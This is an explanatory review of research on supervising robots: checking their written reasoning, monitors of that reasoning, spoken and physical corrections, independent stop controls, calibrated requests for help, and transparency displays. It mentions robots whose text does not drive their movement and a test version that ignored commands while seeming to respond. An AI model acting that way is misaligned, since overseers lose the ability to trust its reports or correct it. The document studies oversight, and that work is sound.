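People can check many of the things a robot writes without knowing whether the text drives the movement. They can look at the drawer when the robot writes "The top drawer is closed," and watch the arm when it writes "I will move left." Even if the text is not a complete record of the decision, an operator who sees the arm reaching for a hammer while the text mentions a screwdriver has a good idea of where to start looking for the fault, and would not have that lead if the robot wrote nothing.

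Watching a robot cannot confirm that it acted for the reason it gives. Someone would have to change the supposed cause, as in the curtain test, and developers are better placed to do this than owners. They could run such tests before selling a robot and publish separate results for familiar and unfamiliar situations, since DeepThinkVLA's dependence on its text varied so much with the other information available to it.

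Software can do some of the routine checking. Karnik and colleagues' monitor flagged 86.4% of Alpamayo's reasoning that an AI judge considered wrong, and 10.3% of the reasoning the judge considered right. When a different AI model judged a sample of 100 scenes, the monitor caught only 71.2% of the wrong reasoning. Using the monitor to correct the text as well increased Alpamayo's computing time by about 81%, which is a serious drawback in a moving car.

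Correcting a robot's false statements does not always improve its performance. DeepThinkVLA's text was right 69.3% of the time about whether the gripper was holding something, and a monitor's corrections raised this to 90.2%. But over 1,509 simulated episodes, the arm's success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

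## How can a person redirect a robot while it works?

A person who wants a robot to move differently needs a command, a push or a button that affects the part of the robot that controls its movement. Correcting the robot's written reasoning may not change what it does, as the experiments with DeepThinkVLA showed. Commands, pushes and buttons differ in how much of the robot's decision-making they affect and how long their effects last.

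| Means | What the owner might say or do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Press a button or say "stop" | The robot halts, but its goal and its way of deciding stay the same |
| Choose another goal | "Leave the mug and take the bowls" | What the robot works on, using skills it already has |
| Correct the movement | "A bit lower", or a push on the arm | How the robot carries out the current step |
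| Alter a preference | "Always carry cups low" | How the robot chooses its movements from now on |

The same words can call for different changes. An owner who says "leave that one" about a mug may still be drinking from it, or may never want the robot to touch it.

### Guiding an arm with short commands

In *Interactive Language*, Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm at Google to push eight plastic blocks around a board in response to ordinary English commands, such as "nudge the yellow heart a bit right". The robot's control policy chose a new movement five times a second, and a person could change the command at any moment. The researchers tested 20 randomly chosen commands from a collection of 87,000 and estimated a success rate of 93.5% across the whole collection.

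People then guided the arm through longer jobs, such as arranging the blocks into a smiley face. With live guidance, 85% of 60 attempts succeeded, compared with 25% when the person had to choose all the commands in advance. The margins of error are wide, at about 16 and 19 percentage points, but much smaller than the 60-point gap between the two results.

Failed commands probably explain only part of the gap. The fixed lists averaged 6.5 commands. If each command had worked 93.5% of the time, independently of the others, about 65% of the lists would have succeeded. A command can also count as successful but leave a block slightly out of place, which spoils the next push. People who could watch and respond gave 15 commands on average, and some of the extra ones were presumably small corrections.

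### Dividing the work between two models

In that experiment the person did all the planning. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave this job to a second neural network. Their system, YAY Robot, controls a pair of arms. Every four seconds, a high-level policy uses recent camera images to select a short instruction, such as "pick up the bag", and a low-level policy turns the instruction into movement.

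A person who sees a mistake can say "stop" and then give a correction, such as "move a bit to the left". The correction temporarily replaces the high-level policy's instruction. The software also saves the correction with the camera images, starting two seconds before the correction to allow for human reaction time. The researchers later train the high-level policy on these records so it learns to issue similar corrections without help.

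One of the tasks was to pack a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag. Without help, the arms packed one item in 65% of 20 trials, two items in 20%, and all three in none. Live corrections raised the success rates at these stages by 25 to 50 percentage points. After the extra training, the arms' success rates without help were 20 to 45 points higher than before. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research.

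YAY Robot sends the person's words straight to the low-level policy, so they have to resemble instructions that this policy has learned. "Move left" describes a movement, but "that's not trash" leaves the robot to work out what to do. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, a system from the company Physical Intelligence, therefore pass the person's words through the high-level model first. Suppose the household robot is reaching for a mug when its owner says "leave that one":

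1. Speech recognition turns the owner's words into text.
2. The high-level model receives the text and the current camera images. It writes a short command, such as "pick up the bowl", and can add a reply to the owner.
3. The software reads the reply aloud and removes it from the command.
4. The low-level model, a vision-language-action model called π0, turns the command into a short series of movements.
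5. The high-level model runs again after one second, or immediately if the owner speaks.

With c for the short command and A for the series of movements, the two levels are

c ~ p_high(· | images, owner's request)

A ~ p_low(· | images, joint positions, c)

The low-level model never receives the owner's sentence, so it can't take its goal from that sentence and ignore the intermediate text, as DeepThinkVLA apparently did. It could still ignore the short command and do whatever the images suggest, like the arm in the salad-dressing experiment.

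Physical Intelligence had many recordings of people steering robots by remote control, but needed examples of people interrupting robots. The researchers cut the recordings into skills lasting one to three seconds and used another model to write a request that could have led to each skill. For "pick up KitKat", the request might be "Can you get me something sweet?"

The Hi Robot tests covered clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who did not know which method was running judged whether each short command suited the request and the scene. On average, Hi Robot's accuracy was over 40% higher than that of a version that used GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, to issue the commands. GPT-4o sometimes issued commands that did not fit the scene, such as "pick up bermuda triangle". The comparison is somewhat uneven,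 because GPT-4o had no training on the robot's data.

Comparisons with simpler versions of the system suggest that both the invented requests in its training data and its division into two levels help. When trained without the invented requests, the high-level model ignored remarks such as "this is not trash". A single policy trained on the same requests often went back to clearing everything off the table.

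When a human expert wrote the short commands for Hi Robot, the low-level model carried them out almost flawlessly, so the system's failures on these tasks came mostly from choosing the wrong command. By contrast, YAY Robot's arms often failed even when a person chose the instructions, and its developers concluded that further progress would have to come from improving the low-level policy.

Shi and colleagues see combining Hi Robot's two levels in one model as a natural next step. Gemini Robotics 1.5 already works in a similar way.

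### Learning from a push

Someone standing beside a robot may find it easier to push its arm than to describe a better movement. Many robots respond to a push like a spring, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Some robots let a person take the lead for a while, but *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that this corrects the motion temporarily and leaves the robot's long-term behaviour unchanged.

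In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treat a person's push on the robot as evidence about what that person wants. Their robot describes each possible path by a few features, such as how low the robot carries a cup. It scores a path by multiplying each feature by its own weight and adding the results, then follows the highest-scoring path.

A push lasts only a moment, so the software has to guess the whole path the person had in mind. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push and spreads the bend smoothly along it, keeping the start and end in place. It then compares the two paths and updates the weights:

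new weights = old weights + step × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

The step is a number that controls how strongly the robot reacts to one push. Suppose the household robot uses two features, how low it carries a mug and how upright it keeps it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its weights are (0.2, 0.8), and its planned path has features (0.3, 0.9), so it carries the mug high and almost upright. The owner pushes the arm down, which also tilts the mug slightly, and the corrected path has features (0.7, 0.8). With a step of 0.5, the calculation is

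(0.2, 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3, 0.8 − 0.9) = (0.4, 0.75)

Both paths scored 0.78 under the old weights, but under the new ones the planned path scores 0.795 and the corrected path scores 0.88. The robot now searches for the best path under these new weights, so it can keep the mug low for the rest of the trip without another push.

But the weight on keeping the mug upright also fell, from 0.8 to 0.75, although the owner never meant to tilt it. To reduce such unintended changes, Losey and colleagues also tried updating only the weight of the feature that changed most, which would give (0.4, 0.8) in this example.

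Ten people tested the learning method on a real robot arm. The robot began each task incorrectly, for example by carrying a cup too high or over a laptop, and participants pushed it towards a path the researchers had shown them. They pushed less, and for less time, than they did when the arm only behaved like a spring. They also rated the learning robot higher for understanding how they wanted the task done (5.1 against 1.7 out of 7).

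However, the participants did not find the robot more predictable. One said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". An owner can therefore get the path they want without understanding the robot any better.

In a second study, 12 people compared the two ways of updating the weights. Changing one weight at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction. It also produced better final weights when the robot had two faults to correct. With a single fault, the robot protected the cup's angle better but learned the correct height less well. The methods did not differ significantly in how hard or how long people had to push.

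### When the robot has no name for the problem

All this assumes the robot already has a feature for whatever the person cares about. The researchers had given it one in the laptop task, but the household robot in the example has features only for height and uprightness.

Suppose the robot's owner pushes its arm because the mug is about to pass over a laptop, and the push also happens to lower the arm. If the corrected path again has features (0.7, 0.8), the update is the same as before, and the new weights are (0.4, 0.75). The robot has learned to carry mugs lower, but it may still carry the next one over the laptop.

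More pushes of this kind would only reinforce the wrong lesson. Tracking uncertainty about the weights would not solve the problem either, since no combination of weights on height and uprightness means "avoid the laptop". *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that the robot also estimate how well its features can explain the person's input, and learn less from a push they explain poorly.

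This should help when the owner pushes the arm sideways, changing neither height nor angle, because the robot then has no good explanation for the push. It helps less when a wrong explanation fits well. If a push lowers the mug by nearly half a metre, the robot will interpret it as a clear request to carry the mug lower, whatever the owner meant. It would help if the owner could say "it's because of the laptop", provided that engineers had given the robot a way to turn the remark into a new feature.

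### Talking to a robot that is touching you

Robots that help people eat or wash need to adapt to each person's preferences for speed and pressure. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BRIDGE, which lets people adjust such a robot by speaking to it and has the robot answer.

BRIDGE starts with a planned path. Each point on the path has a position, a speed and a force, and the software labels it with the nearest part of the person's body. When the person speaks, the robot pauses and sends those words, the labelled path and the most recent exchange to GPT-4.1, a language model. The model returns changes to the path and a sentence for the robot to say. If the request is unclear, the model returns a question instead, and the path stays the same.

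"Go faster" doubles the speed everywhere unless the person specifies how much faster. For "go faster near my wrist", the change fades with distance d from the wrist:

new speed = old speed × (1 + (k − 1) × exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²))

Here k is the requested factor and σ is 7 cm. If k is 2, the robot moves twice as fast at the wrist, about 61% faster 7 cm away and 14% faster 14 cm away. The software also caps the speed at 10 cm per second.

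The researchers tested BRIDGE with 18 people aged 74 to 90 from an independent living community, almost none of whom had experience with autonomous robots. A mobile robot with one arm scratched their forearm, fed them applesauce and wiped their arm with a dry washcloth. Participants did each task three times, once with BRIDGE, once with a version that obeyed commands but never replied, and once with a version that paused after each command and then carried on unchanged. The order of the versions varied.

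All participants preferred BRIDGE, which gives spoken feedback, to the silent version. They rated it as more interactive, were more confident that it had understood them, and found it easier to tell what had changed. The two versions did not differ significantly in perceived control or task success, and with both, participants guided the scratching tool to the target and made the feeding three to four times faster.

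Participants valued the questions more consistently than the confirmations. BRIDGE asked a question after 17% of their remarks, and they liked knowing when it had not understood. Some thought the robot didn't need to repeat what it was about to do, and one expected the repetition to become "annoying" over time.

The version that ignored every command produced the most worrying result. People noticed the problem in the scratching task, where at least three-quarters of their ratings for task success were 2 or lower out of 7. In the washing task, at least three-quarters were 5 or higher, not significantly different from the ratings for BRIDGE. Some of those ratings may only mean that the robot had wiped the arm as promised. But participants also reported feeling changes in force that had not happened. The pause after each command may have contributed, because it looked like a response.

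Wang and colleagues argue that robots therefore need to give clear feedback. But BRIDGE's feedback has a similar weakness, because the language model writes "I'll press harder" at the same time as it writes the change, before the arm has moved. If the motors then failed to apply the extra force, the robot would still have announced it, and the listener might well imagine feeling it. A report based on a force sensor would be better evidence that the command had worked.

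### Why corrections fail

A robot can interpret a correction properly and still be unable to make the movement. In Hi Robot, only the training examples match the two levels to each other's abilities, so the high-level model could accept a request that the low-level model has never learned to carry out. The owner would hear "Sure" and then watch the arm fumble, and rephrasing the request would not help.

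Corrections can also arrive too late. BRIDGE takes an average of 1.7 seconds to act on a remark. The robot stays still while it waits for the language model, but this pause starts only after the person has finished speaking, so an arm moving at maximum speed could travel 20 cm during a two-second sentence. When YAY Robot's arms poured nuts into a bag, people had to speak before the nuts spilled onto the table. Delay can also change the meaning of a correction. If the arm has already moved on to the bowl when the robot processes "leave that one", it may leave the wrong object.

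Many corrections have no lasting effect on the robot. Hi Robot's owner can signal that an interruption is over and that the robot may return to its previous command, but this does not train either model, so the robot may reach for the same mug tomorrow. YAY Robot can learn from corrections, but only after its developers retrain its high-level policy. Losey's robot learns immediately, but the experiments tested this learning only for the rest of the current task. Storing every correction would also cause problems, because an instruction such as "leave that one" often applies for only ten minutes.

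The speaker may also have no right to give the order. Hi Robot's high-level model receives camera images and text but no separate record of who spoke, so a guest, a child or a television could redirect it. With YAY Robot, a stranger's remark could end up in the training data. Similarly, a robot that learns from being pushed may learn from somebody who bumped into it by accident.

One sensible arrangement would be to require more authority for changes that last longer. Anyone nearby should be able to stop the robot, the people it is working for could change its current task, and only the owner could change its preferences. The robot would need a reliable way to recognise people and a record of who changed what.

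### A stop that does not depend on the conversation

Saying "stop" is convenient, but the word has to pass through a microphone, speech recognition and often a language model before the robot stops. Any of these can fail, especially in noise. The person may also be unable to speak clearly, for instance because the robot has just put food in their mouth. If the fault is in the software that interprets commands, a spoken "stop" may not work.

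A robot that can hurt someone therefore needs a stop control that bypasses the language models, the planner and the policy. It could be a button on the robot or a handheld remote that acts directly on the motors or their safety controller. Similarly, the airline crew who could not get out of the automatic approach mode could still switch off the automatic flight systems.

Engineers still have to decide what stopping means for each robot. Cutting the power might make an arm drop a hot pan, and an arm that is pressing too hard on somebody's skin should release the pressure before holding still. The stop also has to last until someone deliberately restarts the robot. YAY Robot's high-level policy issues a new instruction every four seconds, and the next one could otherwise set the arms moving again.

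## When should a robot stop and ask for help?

A stop button or a spoken correction works only if somebody notices the mistake. A robot that asks before it acts can prevent some mistakes that nobody is watching for. It needs to ask often enough to avoid acting on wrong guesses, but if it asks too often, the owner might as well do the job, or may start answering without thinking.

How often a robot should ask for help depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a question takes the owner 10 seconds to answer, and retrieving a mug from the wrong cupboard takes 60 seconds. Asking then saves time on average only if the robot's guess has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. If the robot might put a metal bowl in the microwave, it should ask even when the chance of error is much lower. In both cases it needs a realistic estimate of that chance, but language models are often confident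 when they are wrong.

### Turning confidence into a question

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo for robots that use a language model as their planner. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions.
2. The software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", shuffles the choices and labels them A to E.
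3. It asks the model for the letter of the correct choice, and takes the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that choice.
4. It discards every choice whose confidence is below a cut-off.
5. If exactly one choice remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The software uses letters because a language model tends to assign a long sentence a lower probability than a short one, regardless of what they mean.

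The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a calibration method with a statistical guarantee. Engineers collect N example situations and mark the correct choice in each. The score of an example is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct choice, so a high score means that the model nearly missed it. For an error allowance ε, the software sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest, where

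k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

With 19 examples and an allowance of 20%, k is 20 × 0.8 = 16. If the 16th smallest score is 0.65, the robot keeps every choice with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

Now suppose the owner says "put the mug in the dishwasher" when there are two mugs on the table. The model's confidence is 0.48 for the blue mug, 0.40 for the white one and 0.12 for an option not listed. Both mugs pass the cut-off, so the robot asks which one the owner means.

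The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list. The correct choice passes the cut-off in 16 of those places, so it passes at least 80% of the time. If the person always answers correctly, the robot's plan is then wrong at most 20% of the time. For a task with several steps, the score uses the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, so the 80% applies to the whole task.

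This argument holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate. A poor model produces high scores on the examples, which lowers the confidence a choice needs to be kept. More choices then remain, so the robot asks more questions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 80% is an average over situations like the calibration examples. A robot could meet it by getting every common request right and most requests of some rare kind wrong. It can also make a mistake without asking for help. If the model gives the white mug 0.80 and the owner meant the blue one, only the white mug remains an option, and the robot puts it in the dishwasher without asking. KnowNo limits how often such mistakes happen but gives no warning of them.

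Nineteen examples are also too few in practice, because an unlucky set produces a bad cut-off. By the formula that Ren and colleagues use, one in every hundred sets of 19 examples would give a cut-off that keeps the correct choice at most about 56% of the time, although the average over all sets is 80%. With 400 examples, the 56% rises to about 75%. The researchers used 400 and made the cut-off slightly stricter, so that the target holds for 99% of calibration sets. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

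New conditions are a more serious problem, because the argument about ranks fails if the new situation comes from a different source. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) points out that a working robot's data resemble a time series whose distribution may change. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses general results to calculate how far the error allowance can grow:

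new allowance = ε + (N ÷ (N + 1)) × (2d − d²)

Here d is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. With 19 examples and a d of only 0.1, the allowance rises from 20% to about 38%. This is a worst case, and if a new kitchen doesn't change the robot's errors, the allowance stays at 20%. The owner can't easily tell whether their kitchen changes those errors.

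Some later methods try to preserve some protection by adjusting the cut-off as the robot works, but they control the error rate only over the long run, not at each moment. *When Environments Shift* (2026) calibrates with artificial data that resemble the new environment, which it creates with an image-generating type of neural network. The researchers tested this in a simulator and have not yet covered changes caused by other people or vehicles reacting to the robot.

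The correct action may also be missing from the list. KnowNo includes a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", so that a person who sees it can supply the missing action. This helps only if the model gives that choice enough confidence for KnowNo to keep it. The calibration examples include such cases, so the average already accounts for them, provided that the model omits the right action no more often in the owner's home than in the examples.

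KnowNo counts every failure equally, whether the robot moves the wrong mug or microwaves a metal bowl. Engineers who want fewer dangerous mistakes would have to calibrate separately for dangerous requests, with a lower allowed failure rate and enough examples of such requests.

### How often KnowNo asks

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots in three settings and compared it with another method in two of them. In one of those two, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which were given to the model. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen received ambiguous requests, such as one to dispose of "it" when two things were on the counter. The comparison method added choices in descending order of confidence until their total confidence reached a target. The researchers tuned this method to produce as many correct plans as KnowNo.

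| | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, comparison method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, comparison method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for plans and asked for help less often than the comparison method. But in the kitchen it completed only 76% of the tasks, because the robot also had to carry out the plans. Ren and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the actions succeed and the text describes the objects correctly. If the camera software reports a strip of sunlight as a spill, KnowNo can ask a sensible question about cleaning up a spill that isn't there.

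The robot also needed help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. The researchers had chosen ambiguous tasks, so an ordinary day would probably produce fewer questions. They also assumed that people always answered correctly, but an owner tired of being asked might just pick the first choice. *Help, Anyone?* (2016) observes that many scenarios in research on helping robots assume the robot needs help only once, which avoids this problem.

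When the researchers replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, a weaker model that tended to favour the letters D and E, plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. Newer models should therefore need less help for the same guarantee, though no model can tell which of two mugs the owner means when the description fits both.

In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) try to reduce the number of questions the robot asks by taking the cut-off into account when training the model. When both the correct choice and a rival pass the cut-off, the training penalises the rival's margin above it. In the mug example, that margin is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. Engineers then calibrate the trained model as usual, which preserves the guarantee. The researchers report that robots ask for help substantially less often than with other training methods.

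This answer is incomplete because a robot may be unsure for different reasons. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) mentions 2024 work that separates ambiguity from difficulty. An owner can easily clarify an ambiguous instruction. But if the robot is unsure how to load a dishwasher, offering the same short menu may leave the owner to solve a problem that the robot's developers should have solved.

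### Robots without a list of choices

A vision-language-action model outputs movements directly, so its developers have no list of named actions to narrow down and need another way to tell when the robot needs help. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty about each token that makes up a movement, and trains a second network to recognise patterns in that uncertainty over time that call for help. The method worked most reliably when people had labelled the training data in detail. The researchers used conformal prediction only as a baseline, and they conclude that such models need methods designed for them.

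Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead train a predictor to estimate how far the robot's next movement is from the one an expert would make. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, an expert supplies the movement. The predictor's training includes misleading examples, such as recordings of the wrong task, so that it learns to recognize when the robot's policy is wrong.

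The estimated error in a single movement doesn't reliably show whether the whole task will fail, so Liu and colleagues calibrate the threshold on whole tasks. They run a set of practice tasks with each candidate threshold and count the failures. Suppose the owner will accept failure in 10% of tasks, and engineers run 100 practice tasks for each of 10 candidates. To keep the overall chance of approving a bad threshold below 10%, they limit the chance of wrongly approving each candidate to 1%. If a candidate's true failure rate were exactly 10%, the chance of three or fewer failures would be 0.8%, and the chance of four or fewer would be 2.4%, so the engineers approve only candidates with at most three failures. From these they choose the threshold at which the robot asked for help least often.

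Across three models, this raised the average success rate by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a method that gives the policy similar recordings to imitate but never asks for help. An improvement is unsurprising when an expert takes over the difficult moments. The expert also has to control the arm, which is much more work than choosing between two mugs. The tests used the simulated LIBERO tasks, where Zhou and colleagues had found that models can succeed by memorising movements, so it would be useful to know whether the predictor asks for help when somebody removes the salad dressing.

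### Asking so that a stranger can help

When a robot asks for help, it has to say something a person can act on. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) had small wheeled robots assemble IKEA tables. Something went wrong about every two minutes, for instance when a table leg slipped from a gripper or lay out of reach. The software compared the state of the room with the state its plan required, worked out which human action would fix the difference, and then had to put that action into words.

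Suppose the robot needs the white leg that is on the black table, and another white leg is on the floor. A program that looks only for a fitting description will choose "Give me the white leg", because it is short and correct. It is also useless to somebody who can see two. Tellex and colleagues therefore had the software interpret each candidate sentence as a listener would:

score = fit with the intended action ÷ total fit with all possible actions

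Suppose the short sentence fits each leg at 0.9, so its score is 0.9 ÷ 1.8 = 50%. Adding "that is on the black table" might lower the fit to 0.8 for the intended leg and 0.1 for the other, so the longer sentence would score 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 89%.

In an online test, people saw a picture and a request, then chose which of five videos showed the action that the robot wanted.

| Request | Example | Correct choice |
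|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "Help me." | 21% |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2." | 47% |
| Best-fitting description | "Give me the white leg." | 52% |
| Description tested on a simulated listener | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table." | 64% |
| Written by the researchers | An instruction to pick up the leg lying on the table and put it in the robot's hand | 94% |

The request "Help me" did no better than chance, which was 20%. Modelling the listener improved the software's requests, but sentences the researchers wrote themselves worked far better. Many errors came from the software's small vocabulary, as when people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it.

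The researchers then asked 16 people to work on a separate assembly job and help the robots when asked. Half heard only "Please help me", and the other half heard specific requests. According to *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, people made no errors in 78% of interventions when requests were specific, compared with 57% when they were not. People who heard specific requests also seemed faster and more successful, but with so few participants those differences could be chance. Some participants asked the robot what it meant, but it could not answer because its software could produce requests but not hold a conversation.

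A robot's request can also show that it needs help without showing what people should do. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) describes a robot that wanted passers-by to press the button at a pedestrian crossing. Nine participants easily understood from its sad face that it needed help, but did not know what to do. Many participants commented that its spoken requests were rude, and some found it odd for a robot to address a stranger at all.

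People may be more willing to help a robot that explains why it needs help. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) reports that people were more likely to help a guide robot when it told them what it could not do, but not when it told them what it intended to do. A household robot stuck behind a chair might therefore say, "I can't move furniture. Could you please pull the wooden chair away from the door?"

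### Asking what the person cares about

All these questions concern the next action or the next obstacle. A robot can also be wrong about its owner's general preferences. The robot in the previous section learned from a push to carry mugs lower, when its owner was worried about a laptop. It had no feature for the laptop, and even with one, it might not have known how much the laptop mattered.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that learn from demonstrations in which a person guides the arm through the task by hand. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may move it past a laptop at a distance of 10 cm in one demonstration and 50 cm in the next. The robot cannot tell whether that person doesn't care how close the cup gets to the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup upright to pay attention to the distance.

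Their method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. What counts as a lot differs between an angle and a distance, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who care about a feature and others who ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. The software compares the real demonstrations with these records to find the set of features the person most probably neglected. A language model removes irrelevant features beforehand, such as the distance to a fork, so that the robot doesn't ask about them.

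The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. It learns about the laptop from the new demonstrations and about everything else from the old ones, because people who concentrate on the laptop may become careless about the cup.

Merker and colleagues had 12 people give demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed how it would do the task, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the paths the robot preferred, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the worst and best available paths.

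| Before asking, the robot | Average change |
|---|---|
| Gave no information | −0.018 |
| Showed its own attempt | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Only naming the feature helped. The difference from the other two conditions was statistically significant but small, about 4% of the scale. Most of it seems to have come from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers treated old and new demonstrations alike, the result after naming the feature was −0.017, no better than the rest. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But a robot can justify that weighting only if it knows what the person was concentrating on, which it learns by asking about a particular feature. People who had watched the robot's own attempt often misjudged which feature was the problem.

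Naming the feature did not measurably reduce participants' workload, and they did not clearly prefer it. Five liked it best, five preferred to see the robot's attempt, and two preferred no information. The sentence naming the feature was also ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others kept as far away as they could.

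The robot's statement was always correct in this study because the researchers chose which feature it named. The results therefore show how people respond to a correct statement, not how well the whole system works. Outside the study, the software would have to infer the feature and could get it wrong. If the robot named the cup's angle by mistake, it would discount the careful demonstrations it already had of keeping the cup upright, and still have no information about the laptop.

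Participants also knew from the start that all four features in the task mattered, so nobody could tell the robot that a feature was irrelevant, for example that it could ignore the laptop because it was old. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version should first ask whether a feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does.

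## Do explanations make people better supervisors?

People gave a robot slightly better demonstrations when it named the feature it was unsure about. But supervising a robot is a different job from teaching one, and an explanation could help a supervisor, make no difference, or make them less watchful.

Researchers have judged explanations by several measures, some of which reveal much more about oversight than others. For the household robot that mistook sunlight for a spill, the measures might look like this:

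| Measure | What researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Liking and trust | The owner's rating of the robot on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Understanding | Whether the owner can say why the robot took the hallway |
| Prediction | Whether the owner can say which way it will go when the sun next shines on the floor |
| Calibrated reliance | How many of the robot's good plans the owner accepts, and how many of its bad ones the owner rejects |
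| Timely intervention | Whether the owner stops or corrects the robot before it does any harm |

The last two test oversight most directly, but they are harder to run because the robot has to make mistakes and the researchers have to know which decisions are wrong. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies that varied how much operators could see of an autonomous system's plans and reasoning. Three counted how often operators correctly accepted or rejected the system's advice, and only two reported the results in enough detail to interpret. None measured whether operators stopped a moving robot in time.

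Bhaskara compares the studies in words rather than pooling them into a single effect size. A pooled figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because "high transparency" meant a forecast in some of the studies and a warning about uncertainty in another.

### What a display should show

Several of these studies followed a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, based it on a theory of how people keep track of a changing situation. In that theory, a fighter pilot first perceives three enemy aircraft, then understands what their formation means, and then predicts whether they will attack. The model applies the same steps to what an operator needs to know about a robot:

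1. The robot's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
2. Its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
3. Its projections, such as the likely result and the chance of failure, and how uncertain they are.

The household robot's display could show that the robot is about to take the mug through the hallway. It could add that the robot has detected a spill in the kitchen, and then that the trip will take 40 seconds and the "spill" has a 30% chance of being something else. Chen and colleagues do not think every operator needs all of this. Someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Bhaskara notes that the studies had not tested this idea.

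Chen and colleagues also set out what a good display should achieve, using these categories:

| | Operator goes along with it | Operator overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is right | Proper use | Disuse |
| Robot is wrong | Misuse | Proper disuse if the correction is right, an error if it is not |

A good display should help operators judge when to rely on a robot and when not to. Chen and colleagues did not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who can see that a robot is unreliable ought to trust it less. A higher trust rating is therefore not evidence that a display works. They did expect transparency to increase workload, because it gives the operator more to read.

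### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a group of simulated unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent, which recommended a plan for each mission and offered one alternative. They completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

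The simplest display showed only the plan. The next added the agent's reasons, as text and as a wheel-shaped chart with a wedge for each factor, such as the vehicles' speed. The fullest display also showed what the agent was unsure about, by making wedges transparent and adding statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara reports the results for the two fuller displays and the improvement over the simplest display, whose results can be calculated from these.

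| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Adding reasons improved participants' decisions about both good and bad plans. Adding information about uncertainty led them to reject significantly more bad plans, but made no significant difference to their decisions about good ones.

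These percentages work out to about 5.5 correct decisions out of eight with the plan alone, 6.4 with reasons and 6.9 with the fullest display. Someone who approved every recommendation without looking would have got five right, only about half a decision fewer than participants who saw just the plan. People followed the agent about equally often in the three conditions (about 64%, 67% and 63% of the time), so measuring only how often they took its advice would not have revealed the improvement.

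Neither response time nor workload differed significantly between the displays, although the fuller displays had been expected to increase them. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the simplest, even though they rejected more of its bad plans.

The result is encouraging, but it depends on favourable conditions. The agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the information in its explanations was always accurate. Participants could therefore compare what the agent had considered with the messages about the mission and notice what was missing. Similarly, the owner of the household robot can check a report of a spill by looking at the floor. The experiment does not show what people do when a robot gives a false reason that fits the scene.

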